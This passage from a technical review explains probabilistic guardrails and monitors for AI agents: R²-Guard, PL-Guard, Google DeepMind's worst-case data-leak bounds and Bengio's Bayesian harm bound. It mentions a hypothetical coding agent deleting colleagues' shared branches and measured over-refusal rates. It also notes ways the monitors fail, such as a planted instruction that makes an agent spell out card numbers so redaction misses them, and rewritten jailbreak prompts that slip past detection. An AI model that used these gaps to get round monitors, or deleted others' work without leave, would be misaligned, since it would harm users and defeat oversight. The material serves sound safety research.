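The product contains p_i for each true statement and 1 − p_i for each false one, so it treats the classifiers' scores as independent. The exponential rewards obedience to the rules. An assignment that breaks a rule of weight 2 misses a factor of e², about 7.4. The probability of "unsafe" is then

P(unsafe) = Σ F(μ) over assignments with "unsafe" true / Σ F(μ) over all assignments

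This is called a marginal probability, because the sums run over every possible state of the other statements.

In a simple example, the single category self-harm has a score of 0.6, "unsafe" has an initial score of 0.48, and the rule "self-harm implies unsafe" has weight 2. Only one of the four assignments breaks the rule.

| Self-harm | Unsafe | Product of scores | Rule obeyed | Factor F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
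| true | true | 0.288 | yes | 2.13 |
| true | false | 0.312 | no | 0.31 |
| false | true | 0.192 | yes | 1.42 |
| false | false | 0.208 | yes | 1.54 |

The assignments with "unsafe" true add up to 3.55 out of 5.40, so the probability of "unsafe" rises from 0.48 to about 0.66.

Indirect rules make the category scores more consistent. If a classifier gives "self-harm intent" 0.8 but "self-harm" only 0.5, an unbreakable rule that intent implies self-harm lowers the first score to 0.67 and raises the second to 0.83.

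Each new statement doubles the number of assignments, so the full sum for n statements has 2ⁿ terms. With 36 statements (35 categories and "unsafe"), that is about 69 billion terms for every message.

### Probabilistic circuits

A probabilistic circuit avoids the long sum by organising the calculation as a network. Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, describes three kinds of node. Input nodes hold the distributions of single variables or small groups of them. Product nodes multiply their inputs, which treats them as independent. Sum nodes take a weighted average of their inputs, as one would for a population made up of several groups.

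Suppose 10% of conversations are hostile and the rest are ordinary. A hostile conversation contains violence with probability 0.5 and illegal advice with probability 0.4, independently of each other. For an ordinary conversation, the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01. The circuit has a product node for each kind of conversation and a sum node on top:

P(violence and illegal advice) = 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.01 ≈ 0.020

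For violence alone, one replaces the inputs for illegal advice by 1, since the probabilities of its two values add up to 1:

P(violence) = 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.068

Dividing one result by the other gives a 30% chance of illegal advice in a violent conversation, compared with 4.9% in conversations overall. The circuit therefore represents a strong correlation, even though each product node assumes independence.

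The replacement by 1 is valid under two conditions. One is decomposability, which requires that the inputs of a product node share no variables. The sum of a product then equals the product of the sums, so each input can be summed separately over its own variables. This equality would fail if two inputs shared a variable. For example, if the shared variable is true with probability 0.5 in both inputs, the sum of the products is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, but the product of the sums is 1.

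Smoothness requires that all inputs of a sum node cover the same variables. Suppose one input covered violence and illegal advice and another covered only violence. Summing over illegal advice should count the second input twice, once for each value of illegal advice, but the circuit would count it only once. Choi and Darwiche note in *On Relaxing Determinism in Arithmetic Circuits* (2017) that any circuit can be made smooth with modest overhead.

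If the circuit is smooth and decomposable, a single pass through it computes any marginal in time proportional to the number of connections. These two properties are not enough for finding the most probable combination of categories, as the review *Building Expressive and Tractable Probabilistic Generative Models* (2024) notes.

Circuits are fast, but Peharz explains that some distributions that another kind of model can describe compactly need an exponentially large circuit. He also warns that all inferences are worthless if the model departs too far from reality.

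### Whether the fast version is exact

Kang and Li call their faster version a probabilistic circuit. It sorts the categories into clusters according to the rules between them. For each cluster in turn, it computes the full sum over that cluster's categories and "unsafe", then uses the resulting probability of "unsafe" as the input for the next cluster.

This procedure gives the exact marginal of the full rule set if no rule connects two clusters. For each value u of "unsafe", the sum of the factors then splits into

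p(u) × g₁(u) × g₂(u) × …

where p(u) is the initial probability of u and g_k(u) is the sum over the assignments of cluster k. Each step multiplies in one of these terms. Rescaling the two results after a step, so that they add up to 1, leaves their ratio unchanged. But if a rule connects categories in different clusters, no step contains both of them. The procedure then ignores the rule, and its answer is only an approximation to the marginal of the full set.

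The published rules would allow an exact and fast calculation. The 35 categories fall into 19 groups with no indirect rules between them, and the largest group has four categories. Summing group by group takes 168 terms instead of 69 billion and gives the same answer. Kang and Li instead use an automatic clustering method, whose result depends on the number of clusters they choose. In the paper's example, the full sum gives 0.63 and the layered version gives 0.65, so the two calculations were not equivalent. The clustering may have separated categories linked by a rule, or the two versions may have used different weights.

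Despite the discrepancy, both versions had the same average score across the benchmarks, and the layered version took only about 6% as much reasoning time.

### Counting the same evidence twice

If the operator adds a second self-harm classifier that copies the 0.6 output of the one in the example, and gives it the same rule with weight 2, the probability of "unsafe" rises from 0.66 to 0.80. The copy adds no information about the message. The probability rises even with exact arithmetic because the model counts the copy as independent evidence.

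With direct rules alone, the formula simplifies. Each rule multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by

1 / [1 − p(1 − e^(−w))]

For p = 0.6 and w = 2, the multiplier is 2.08, so a third copy would bring the probability to 0.89, and a fifth to 0.97. The multiplier is never below 1, so a direct rule cannot lower the probability, and even low scores add up. If 35 classifiers each output 5% and every rule has a weight of 5.6, about the average that Kang and Li obtained, an initial probability of 10% rises to 40%.

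R²-Guard's rule list contains near-duplicates of this kind. Five direct rules start from self-harm categories, three from OpenAI, one from Llama Guard and one from Aegis, another guard model. The list has no rule that classifiers from different providers tend to agree. In the example with two copies, adding an unbreakable rule that they always agree lowers the result only from 0.80 to 0.74, because the formula still multiplies in both scores of 0.6. Evidence may be double-counted even with a single category, since the classifier behind the initial 0.48 read the same message.

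Smaller weights could compensate. If both rules had a weight of 0.71 instead of 2, the two copies together would give 0.66 again, at least for these scores. One of Kang and Li's methods, real learning, fits the weights to labelled messages and could find such values, because a redundant classifier adds no accuracy on real data.

Their other method, pseudo-learning, needs no labelled messages but cannot correct for duplicates. It works as follows:

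1. Draw a score for each category uniformly at random between 0 and 1.
2. Discard draws that contradict an implication, for example a high score for "self-harm instructions" with a low one for "self-harm".
3. Label the draw unsafe if any score exceeds 0.5, and safe otherwise.
4. Choose the weights that best predict these labels.

The simulated scores are independent except where the implications link them, so training on them cannot capture agreement between real classifiers. If the method draws all 35 scores together, as the description suggests, fewer than one accepted draw in 100 million would be labeled safe. Weights fitted to such labels carry no information about how often real messages with given scores are harmful.

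The choice of weights hardly changed the measured performance. On OpenAI's moderation data, Kang and Li gave all rules the same weight and tried values from 5 to 1,000, with almost identical results. The multiplier explains why. At a weight of 5, e^(−w) is already below 0.01, so larger weights barely change it. (Google DeepMind's upper bounds on data leaks, the subject of the next section, deal with unknown correlation by assuming the worst case.)

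### What the experiments measured

The 2024 preprint of *R2-Guard* compared the system with eight other guardrails on six benchmarks, and the published version extended this to eleven. The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises what share of alarms is correct at each detection rate. R²-Guard averaged 0.882. The best competitor, which approximates logical rules by simple arithmetic, averaged 0.835. Taking the highest score from the same classifiers that R²-Guard uses gave 0.833. This last comparison is the most informative because only the method of combining the classifiers' scores differs.

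Most of the gain appears to come from the indirect rules. Direct rules alone gave an average of 0.841. The formula returns the initial score for "unsafe" unchanged when only indirect rules are used or when all weights are set to zero, so both settings should perform equally well. But on OpenAI's moderation data, the paper reports an AUPRC of 0.275 for indirect rules alone and 0.854 for zero weights. The two experiments presumably used different inputs, which makes the contribution of the rules harder to judge.

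Kang and Li did not measure calibration. AUPRC, like AUROC, does not change when scores are inflated but keep the same order. The paper illustrates the benefit of the rules with a message about a person who wants to hurt herself after a drunken sexual encounter. The classifiers give it 0.32 for self-harm, 0.42 for self-harm intent, 0.45 for sexual content and 0.48 for "unsafe". R²-Guard raises the "unsafe" score to 0.63 or 0.65, which Kang and Li call more appropriate. This puts a harmful message above a threshold of 0.5, but Kang and Li report no outcome counts that would show whether 0.65 is a better probability than 0.48.

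The tests against attacks have a related weakness. They measured the detection rate at a threshold of 0.5 on AdvBench, which contains only harmful prompts, so they give no false-alarm rate at that threshold. Such a test favours a system whose direct rules can only raise the score. Without an attack, R²-Guard's layered version caught every prompt, while the highest-score method caught 88%. The layered version still caught at least 94% when attackers added optimised strings or evolved their prompts from a pool of known attacks. When attackers had a language model rewrite the prompts, detection fell to 58% with one method and 37% with another, though Kang and Li suspect that some rewritten prompts were less harmful than the originals.

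ShieldAgent (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025), a later system from the same group, applies weighted rules to the actions of AI agents. A language model extracts the rules from policy documents and merges redundant ones, which should reduce double-counting. For the coding agent trying to delete shared branches, the statements might include "other people use this branch" and "the user asked for this deletion", and the system would use tools to mark each as true or false. Chen and colleagues found the absolute probabilities "usually unstable" and expected a fixed threshold on them to cause many false alarms. ShieldAgent therefore compares the probability of the situation with the action to its probability without the action, and allows the action if the difference is above a limit that the user can adjust. Its false-alarm rate was 4.8%, but it does not give the operator a probability that the deletion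 will do harm.

### PL-Guard: a language model's judgements as uncertain facts

*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the category classifiers with a language model. A chat model drafts a reply to the prompt. The language model then takes the prompt and the draft and scores a list of statements, called predicates, such as "the response refuses". Each score is computed from the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word, normalised as in a guard model.

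These scores become the probabilities of basic facts in ProbLog, a logic programming language in which such facts are independent of one another. The policy consists of rules such as "if the request is benign and the response refuses, this is over-refusal". ProbLog calculates the probability of a rule's conclusion by adding up the probabilities of all combinations of facts that imply it. For a rule with two independent conditions, the result is the product of the conditions' probabilities.

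In one case, a user asked how to blow up a balloon, and the draft reply refused. The model gave a probability of 0.867 that the reply was a refusal and 0.621 that the context was benign. ProbLog computed a probability of 0.539 for over-refusal, above the threshold of 0.5, so PL-Guard instructed the chat model to answer. This decision depended on the assumption that the two facts were independent. Without that assumption, the probability that both hold could be anywhere from 0.488 to 0.621, and at the lower end PL-Guard would have kept the refusal.

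Correlation can also make a result too low. Suppose the request and the reply each have a 0.6 probability of being harmful. Multiplying the two gives 0.36, which is below the threshold. But if replies are harmful exactly when requests are, the probability that both are harmful is 0.6, and PL-Guard should intervene.

PL-Guard chooses an action based on the probability of the most likely rule violation, not the probability that at least one rule is violated. Chatterji and colleagues wanted to prevent many weak suspicions from adding up. If eight independent violations each had a probability of 10%, the probability of at least one would be 57%, enough to trigger a refusal even though no single violation is likely. The choice is sensible for a policy with many overlapping rules, but the number that triggers the action is only a lower bound on the probability that at least one rule is violated.

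Chatterji and colleagues tested PL-Guard on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. They measured unsafe compliance, the share of unsafe prompts that received harmful guidance, and over-refusal, the share of safe prompts that the system refused or answered with unnecessary restrictions. A separate language model, Qwen3.5, assessed the replies.

| Method | Unsafe compliance | Over-refusal |
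|---|---|---|
| Chat model alone | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Policy added to the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| Language model as judge, then revision | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

Compared with the judge, PL-Guard prevented 11 more harmful replies and caused 23 more unnecessary refusals. It ran at only one threshold, so it is unclear whether it is better at distinguishing harmful cases or just stricter. Plotting both error rates over many thresholds would show which. More detailed policies helped slightly. Going from 4 predicates to 16 reduced unsafe compliance from 2.0% to 0.5%, a difference of three prompts, and going to 24 brought no further improvement.

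### Editable rules and uncalibrated inputs

The clearest advantage of these systems is that an operator can see why they reached a result. In one failure, a user asked how to obtain another person's official record, and PL-Guard put the probability of a harmful request at 0.060. The logic had combined its inputs correctly, but the policy had no predicate for whether the user was authorised to see the record. Chatterji and colleagues suggest adding one, which requires no retraining. They note that the reply, which directed the user to the responsible government office, was arguably safe. Kang and Li added classifiers for hate, sexual content, harassment and violence to R²-Guard one at a time, with new rules for each, and R²-Guard handled the new categories well. The operator of the coding agent could add a rule about shared branches in the same way and later check which fact had caused a block.

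The rules do not turn the input scores into true probabilities. Chatterji and colleagues say that PL-Guard's scores are not calibrated and propose temperature scaling as a next step. R²-Guard takes some of its scores from Llama Guard, which Liu and colleagues found to be overconfident.

Calibrated inputs can still produce an overstated result. In the example with two copies, the result would rise to 0.80 even if both classifiers were perfectly calibrated for self-harm. An operator with labelled cases could apply Platt scaling to the final output, which would correct an overstatement that is similar across cases. But a result of 0.80 can come from two copies of one classifier or from two classifiers with independent errors. The true risk may differ between these cases, and a correction that uses only the final number gives both the same corrected value.

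## Google DeepMind's upper bounds on an agent's risk of leaking data

A monitor that multiplies the probabilities of individual facts assumes that the facts are independent, but the operator rarely knows whether they are. In June 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method that does not need this assumption. Their monitor uses the probabilities of the individual facts to compute the highest possible probability of a policy violation, however the facts are related. The operator blocks an action if this upper bound reaches a chosen limit.

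The policies in the agent experiments concern data leaks. An agent reads, edits and combines files, then tries to send one to somebody outside the company. The monitor must then calculate how likely the file is to contain sensitive data.

### From yes-or-no facts to probabilities

The method builds on monitors that check an agent's tool calls, the commands and requests through which it acts, against formal rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes one such monitor, called FORGE. It runs outside the agent, intercepts each tool call before it takes effect, and records which earlier messages and results may have influenced it. The rules are written in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for database queries. One rule denies any action that sends sensitive data to an external recipient and depends on untrusted input.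 Other rules pass on the labels "sensitive" and "untrusted", so anything that depends on a sensitive file also counts as sensitive. This works even if the agent's own language model does not recognise an attack.

Facts in ordinary Datalog are either true or false, whereas a detector of personal data outputs a probability. Suppose an agent sends two messages to the same outsider, and the detector gives them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 of containing personal data. Both are below a cut-off of 0.5, so the monitor records both as clean. But if the two events are independent, the probability that at least one message contains personal data is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75 ≈ 0.59. If the messages never both contain it, the probability is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. A cut-off of 0.2 would stop both messages, but it would also stop a single message with a probability of 0.25, a risk the operator may be willing to accept.

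DeepMind's monitor keeps the detector's probabilities and applies the operator's limit only to the final result.

### An example with four commands

An employee asks an agent to redact a.txt, combine it with b.txt and send the result to a vendor. The agent runs four commands:

1. Redact a.txt and save the result as i1.txt.
2. Join b.txt and i1.txt into i2.txt.
3. Copy i2.txt to res.txt.
4. Send res.txt to the vendor.

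The monitor has a rule for each kind of command. A redacted file is sensitive if the original was sensitive and the redaction failed. A joined file is sensitive if either part was, and a copy is sensitive if the original was. The vendor therefore receives sensitive data if b.txt is sensitive, or if a.txt is sensitive and the redaction fails.

The inputs are a probability of 0.9 that a.txt is sensitive, 0.2 that b.txt is, and 0.1 that the redaction fails. Under independence, the redacted file is sensitive with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the probability of a leak is

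0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272

The worst case follows from the Fréchet bounds, which hold for any two events A and B with probabilities p and q:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(p, q)

max(p, q) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, p + q)

If two events have probabilities p and q, the probability of "and" is at most the smaller of the two. The probability of "or" is p + q minus the probability of both, so it is highest when the events never happen together. The probability that the redacted file is sensitive is therefore at most min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.1, and the probability of a leak is at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

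Some joint distribution has to reach both maxima at once for 30% to be the true worst case, and one does:

| Share of cases | a.txt sensitive | Redaction fails | b.txt sensitive | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 20% | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 60% | yes | no | no | no |
| 10% | no | no | no | no |

Adding up the rows gives the required 90%, 10% and 20%. With a limit of 30%, the monitor would block the transfer, but one that assumes independence would allow it.

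The risk is lowest, at 20%, if the redaction fails only on files that contain nothing sensitive. The 30% bound is therefore not a calibrated probability, and an action with a 30% bound may well be safer than one with a 25% bound.

The bound also depends on how the developers measured the failure rate. If they tested the redaction tool only on sensitive files, 0.1 is the probability of failure given that the file is sensitive. If a.txt resembles the test files, the probability that it is sensitive and the redaction fails is then exactly 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the worst case falls to 29%.

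### The exact calculation and its size

Applying the Fréchet bounds one step at a time can overstate the worst case by counting the same fact twice. If the agent copies b.txt and then joins the copy to the original, the bound for "or" gives 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. But the copy is sensitive exactly when the original is, so the correct answer is 0.2.

DeepMind's exact version avoids this by considering all the facts together. It lists every combination of truth values for the input facts and the facts derived from them, and gives each combination an unknown probability. It then maximises the total probability of the combinations with a leak, under these conditions:

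- A combination that contradicts the rules has probability zero.
- The combinations in which an input fact is true add up to that fact's given probability, or to a value within a given range.
- All probabilities are at least zero and add up to 1.

This is a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the conditions are weighted sums. Solvers handle linear programs well, but this one doubles in size with each added fact. The file example has six facts and 64 combinations, of which the rules allow eight. With 40 facts there are about 1.1 trillion combinations. Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2009), in *Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization*, had studied the same kind of program for planning problems, such as where to build facilities when demand is uncertain. They trace the idea of optimising against the worst joint distribution to the economist Herbert Scarf in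 1958.

Assuming independence does not make the problem easy either. The 27.2% above is a weighted model count, which is the sum of the probabilities of all combinations of facts that make a formula true. Each combination's probability is the product of its facts' probabilities. ProbLog also computes a weighted model count in PL-Guard. Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024) explain in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* that computing such counts is #P-complete, which means that it is as hard as counting all the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Even approximating a weighted model count with a guaranteed relative error is NP-hard.

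Random sampling is a practical way to estimate large risks under independence, but Maene and colleagues note that it needs more samples as the probability shrinks. The worst case is also hard to compute. Ramachandra (2026) notes in *Dimension Dependent Correlation Gap Bounds under Restricted Independence* that computing it is NP-hard even for a class of well-behaved functions in which each additional event adds less the more events have already occurred.

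*Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (Wang, Halalingaiah and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system, Praline, which reduces the size of the problem by using what the user knows about the facts. The user states some conditional probabilities and groups facts that may be correlated, so Praline needs joint probabilities only within each group. It starts with rough lower and upper bounds and tightens them until they are within a chosen distance of the exact bounds. In one example about paths through a network, the user's information allows any probability between 0.34 and 0.42, and Praline reports that range. This tightening can take a long time, which is a problem for a monitor that has to answer before an action runs.

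### Tracking pairs of facts

DeepMind's faster version keeps only the probability that each fact is true and the probability that both facts in each pair are true. For 40 facts, that is 820 numbers instead of 1.1 trillion.

Pairs are enough to express the rules, because any rule with more than two conditions can be split into steps with two conditions each. For the joined file in the example, the condition is

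P(i2) = P(i1) + P(b) − P(i1 and b)

The program then looks for the table of pair probabilities that gives the highest risk. The table must also be positive semidefinite. If x₁, x₂ and so on are 1 for true facts and 0 for false ones, this means that for any choice of weights c,

E[(c₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …)²] ≥ 0

when one works out the average from the table. A true average of squares can never be negative, so every real distribution passes this test. Optimisation problems with such a condition are called semidefinite programs, and the time to solve them grows only polynomially with their size.

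The result can be too high but never too low. Every joint distribution that the exact program considers yields a table that meets all the conditions and has the same probability of a leak. The faster program therefore searches all the real possibilities, along with some tables that belong to no distribution at all. (A numerical solver stops slightly short of the optimum, so a strict guarantee needs a small safety margin.)

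The file and its copy show how an impossible table can raise the bound. The rule for copying requires only that the two files have the same probability of being sensitive, 0.2, not that they be sensitive in the same cases. The faster program can therefore treat them as never both sensitive and return 40% for the joined file, although the exact program returns 20%.

Positive semidefiniteness is also a fairly weak condition on its own. Under the constraints that the DeepMind researchers list, the probability that a.txt is sensitive and the redaction fails could reach 18% in the file example, even though the redaction fails in only 10% of cases. The final bound would then be about 50%, but requiring each pair to satisfy the Fréchet bounds brings it back to 30%. The software probably imposes a similar requirement, since its results closely match those of the exact program in the experiments.

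Users can tighten the bound by declaring that two facts are independent, positively correlated or negatively correlated. A wrong declaration can make the bound too low.

### How much dependence matters

Suppose an agent's task has 100 steps, each with a 1% risk of leaking data. The total risk depends almost entirely on how the steps are related.

| Relation between the steps | Probability of at least one leak |
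|---|---|
| All steps leak in the same tasks | 1% |
| The steps are independent | 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% |
| No two steps leak in the same task | 100% |

All three are plausible. If every step uses the same redaction tool on the same data, the steps probably fail together. If exactly one of 100 files contains a password and nobody knows which, each file has a 1% chance of containing it, and an agent that sends all of them is certain to leak the password. Similarly, if the coding agent deletes a batch of 20 shared branches, and each has a 5% chance of being one that a colleague still needs, the risk of losing somebody's work is between 5% and 100%.

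For risks of this "at least one" kind, Agrawal and colleagues proved that the worst case is at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times the figure calculated by assuming independence. An operator who assumes independence here therefore can't underestimate the risk by more than that factor. The example with 100 steps comes close to the limit.

When a leak requires several failures at once, there is no fixed limit on how much assuming independence can underestimate the risk. If an agent runs a redaction tool twice and each run fails 10% of the time, the probability that both fail is 1% under independence. But the second run will probably miss what the first one missed, so the true figure may be close to 10%. With five runs, independence gives 0.001%, which is 10,000 times lower than the worst case of 10%. Assuming independence is therefore most dangerous when an operator relies on several layers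 of protection.

Wang and colleagues give a medical example of the same error. A patient has chest pain but has not yet had any tests. In their program, an abnormal heart trace has a probability of 3%, a high level of the blood marker troponin has one of 2%, and the two together with chest pain indicate heart disease with a probability of 85%. Assuming independence leads to an estimate of 0.07% for heart disease. But the program also states that 90% of patients with chest pain and high troponin have an abnormal trace. This alone gives 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.85 ≈ 1.5%, and the full range is 1.5% to 2.1%. (The numbers are illustrative and do not describe real patients.)

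Even if a check finds no correlation between any two steps, the total risk can be much higher than it would be if all the steps were independent. Suppose that exactly one of the 100 steps leaks in 99% of tasks, with each step equally likely to be the one. All 100 leak in 0.01% of tasks, and none leaks in the remaining 0.99%. Each step then leaks in 1% of tasks, and any two steps leak together in 0.01%, as two independent steps would. Yet the total risk is 99%, compared with 63% if all 100 steps were independent. Ramachandra describes a general result: for the risk that at least one of several events happens, knowing that all pairs are independent lowers the worst case by at most a quarter.

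### Estimating how often a tool fails

The method needs an upper limit for each input probability. For a tool's failure rate, the DeepMind researchers use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which takes into account how many tests the developers ran. If the tool failed k times in n tests, the 95% upper bound is the rate u at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of only 5%:

Σ C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k

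Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. At any failure rate above u, a result at least as good as the observed one would have a probability below 5%. Scholz's *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial* (2007) shows that u is also the 95% quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, so a single spreadsheet function can compute it.

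| Failures | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 2.95% |
| 12 of 1,600 | 0.75% | 1.21% |
| 10 of 100 | 10% | 16.4% |
| 4 of 20 | 20% | 40.1% |

The last row uses the numbers from a worked example in *Confidence intervals*, a page by NIST, the US standards institute. After n tests without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n.

If the failure rate of 0.1 in the file example came from 10 failures in 100 tests, the monitor should use 0.164 instead, which raises the worst-case risk of a leak from 30% to 36.4%. Uncertainty about the failure rate therefore adds 6.4 points, more than the 2.8 points added by the dependence between the facts.

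Clopper–Pearson bounds are exact in the finite-sample sense, meaning that a 95% upper bound falls below the true failure rate in at most 5% of cases, whatever that rate is. Scholz points out that this chance of error is a second risk, in addition to the failure rate. These second risks add up across tools, so three separate 95% bounds are guaranteed to all hold with only 85% confidence. An operator who wants 95% confidence overall needs about 98.3% for each bound.

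This works for tools because developers can test them repeatedly. The probability that a particular file is sensitive has to come from a classifier, and the upper bound on a leak is valid only if the range given for that probability contains the true value.

### What the experiments tested

The DeepMind researchers used 197 command-line trajectories from the Intercode benchmark and 377 trajectories of tool-using agents from ATBench. The Intercode tasks contain no data transfers, so the researchers added one at the end of each. They excluded tasks with more than 12 input facts and rules combined, because the exact program could not handle larger ones.

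The researchers randomly generated the input probabilities for the classifiers and for redaction failures. They treated the exact program's upper bound as the correct answer for each trajectory, and the monitor was supposed to block if that bound reached the limit. The tests included no data on whether leaks actually occurred, so they measure how well the faster program reproduces the exact one on small problems, not how often the monitor would stop a real leak.

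The table gives results for a limit of 0.2. Precision is the share of a method's blocks that the exact program also made, and recall is the share of the exact program's blocks that the method also made.

| Method | Intercode precision | Intercode recall | ATBench precision | ATBench recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's faster program | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Praline | 0.979 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
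| Independent sampling | 1.000 | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.884 |
| Yes-or-no facts | 0.986 | 0.716 | 1.000 | 0.835 |

Praline lost some precision because it had to stop after 15 seconds and fall back on its rough bounds. DeepMind's program took 0.221 seconds on average for Intercode and 0.303 for ATBench, while Praline took about 1.0 and 7.2 seconds. On a third benchmark, about leaks through the power consumption of cryptographic software, DeepMind's program was slower, taking 1.9 seconds against Praline's 0.3. Its precision fell to 0.983 on ATBench at a limit of 0.8, so a few of its bounds there were too high.

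The recall of 0.600 for independent sampling overstates the effect of assuming independence. The exact program uses the highest value in each input's range, but the sampler drew a random value from the range. In a second experiment on Intercode, the researchers gave the sampler the highest values too, and its recall at the same limit was 0.958. Most of the original gap therefore appears to come from the lower inputs. At a limit of 0.5, the corrected sampler's recall was 0.830, so assuming independence still caused it to miss about a sixth of the cases. This measure counts the assumption as an error even if the facts are independent, because the correct answer is always the worst case.

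Assuming independence can also overstate the risk. When the researchers declared all input files positively correlated, sensitive data tended to occur in the same tasks, which lowers the chance that at least one file is sensitive. At a limit of 0.2, only 60.6% of the sampler's blocks were correct, compared with 98.2% for DeepMind's program. The experiment presumably used a stronger condition for positive correlation than the one the researchers give. Their stated condition also allows independence, so the worst case under it cannot be lower than the risk calculated by assuming independence.

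### Long histories, unknown tools and attackers

The researchers are mainly concerned that the bound approaches 100% as an agent's history grows. If an agent combines files that each have a 1% chance of being sensitive, the bound reaches 30% after 30 files and 100% after 100. A monitor with a 30% limit would then block almost every transfer at the end of a long task. The worst-case calculation is only part of the cause. If the monitor assumed independence instead, the risk would still pass 30% after 36 files, so the agent could combine only six more. Better input probabilities would help more. A tool with no failures in 300 tests gets an upper bound of 1% even if its true failure rate is one in 100,000, and the monitor adds that excess at every step.

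The calculation also takes longer for larger histories, and the latencies above come from small ones. The monitor could ask the user for approval whenever the calculation takes too long, but the researchers warn that people tire of frequent requests and that this fallback would defeat the purpose of an autonomous agent.

The rules are harder to get right than the probabilities. It is obvious where sensitive data ends up when a file is copied, but not when a command such as xargs runs other commands, and the researchers had to model such cases by hand. Real agents often write and run their own scripts, which nobody can describe in advance. Datalog treats whatever it cannot derive as false, so if the monitor has no rule connecting a script's output to its input, it counts the output as clean and its upper bound is too low. Treating the output as sensitive whenever any input might be sensitive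 avoids this error but causes more unnecessary blocks.

The method also assumes that attackers cannot change the failure rates. A redaction tool may miss one card number in 100 in ordinary documents but miss every card number spelled out in words. If a malicious instruction in a document leads the agent to write numbers that way, the failure rate measured on ordinary documents no longer applies. In the file example, a redaction tool that always fails raises the worst case from 30% to 100%, but the monitor would still calculate 30% from the old failure rate and allow the transfer if the limit were above 30%.

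## Bengio and colleagues' Bayesian bound on the probability of harm

DeepMind's upper bound allows for any relation between the facts, but it takes the rules about how data spreads as given, and a missing rule can make the bound too low. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and colleagues including Cohen have proposed a guardrail that allows for errors in the rules themselves. Their 2024 paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025. Because nobody knows the true theory of the world, the guardrail considers the theories that are still plausible given the data, finds the one that gives the highest probability of harm from a proposed action, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a limit. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this probability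 is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

### Theories and the committee

In this framework, a theory assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations and a probability of harm to any action in any context. Harm is a variable H that is either 1 or 0. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which Bayes' rule updates to a posterior as data come in. For the coding agent that proposes to delete shared branches, three theories, each with a prior of one third, might remain after the agent has looked around the repository. The numbers in this example are invented.

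| Theory | Posterior | Probability that the deletion does harm |
|---|---|---|
| A: all the branches are abandoned | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| B: one of them may still be useful | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| C: a colleague's unfinished work exists only there | 0.05 | 0.6 |

The usual Bayesian estimate is the average, weighted by the posterior:

0.70 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.6 ≈ 3.6%

But if theory C is true, the probability of harm is 60%, yet an operator who blocks actions only when the estimated risk is above 5% would let the deletion go ahead.

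Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people. All the members' theories fit the data equally well, and one member is right, but nobody knows which. The average of their forecasts can be too low if the correct member is in a minority that expects harm, but the highest forecast can never be too low. In practice, some theories fit the data much better than others, and there is nearly always some far-fetched theory under which an action is dangerous. The guardrail therefore needs a rule for leaving out theories that have become too implausible.

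### When the observations are independent

The mathematics is simplest if all observations are independent draws from the same distribution. Suppose the list of theories is finite or countable, no two theories are the same distribution, and the prior gives the true theory nonzero probability. By Proposition 3.1, the posterior probability of the true theory then converges to 1 with probability 1 as observations accumulate, a property called posterior consistency.

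It holds because each observation, on average, raises the log-odds of the truth against any rival. This average gain is the relative entropy between their predictions, which is positive whenever they differ. If a coin is fair and a rival theory gives it a 60% chance of heads, the average gain is about 0.02 per toss. Over 500 tosses, gains of that size multiply the odds by about 27,000, although luck can make the actual factor much larger or smaller.

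Proposition 3.3 uses this to bound the probability of harm. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by its probability of harm and picks the theory with the largest product. In the example, the products are 0.0007, 0.005 and 0.03, so it picks theory C and outputs that theory's probability of harm, 60%. The bound holds because, with enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior, so any rival with at least as large a product must also have at least as large a probability of harm.

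The proposition does not specify how much data is enough. If theory C were true but its posterior had fallen to 0.5% by chance, theory B would have the largest product, and the guardrail would report 2% instead of 60%. An agent's observations are also not independent, because each action affects what the agent sees next.

### When each observation depends on the last

If the observations are not independent, the posterior may never concentrate on the true theory. For example, two theories can disagree about the first observation and agree about all later ones, so further data cannot distinguish them. But the true theory's posterior probability is unlikely to fall far below its prior, and this is enough to bound the probability of harm.

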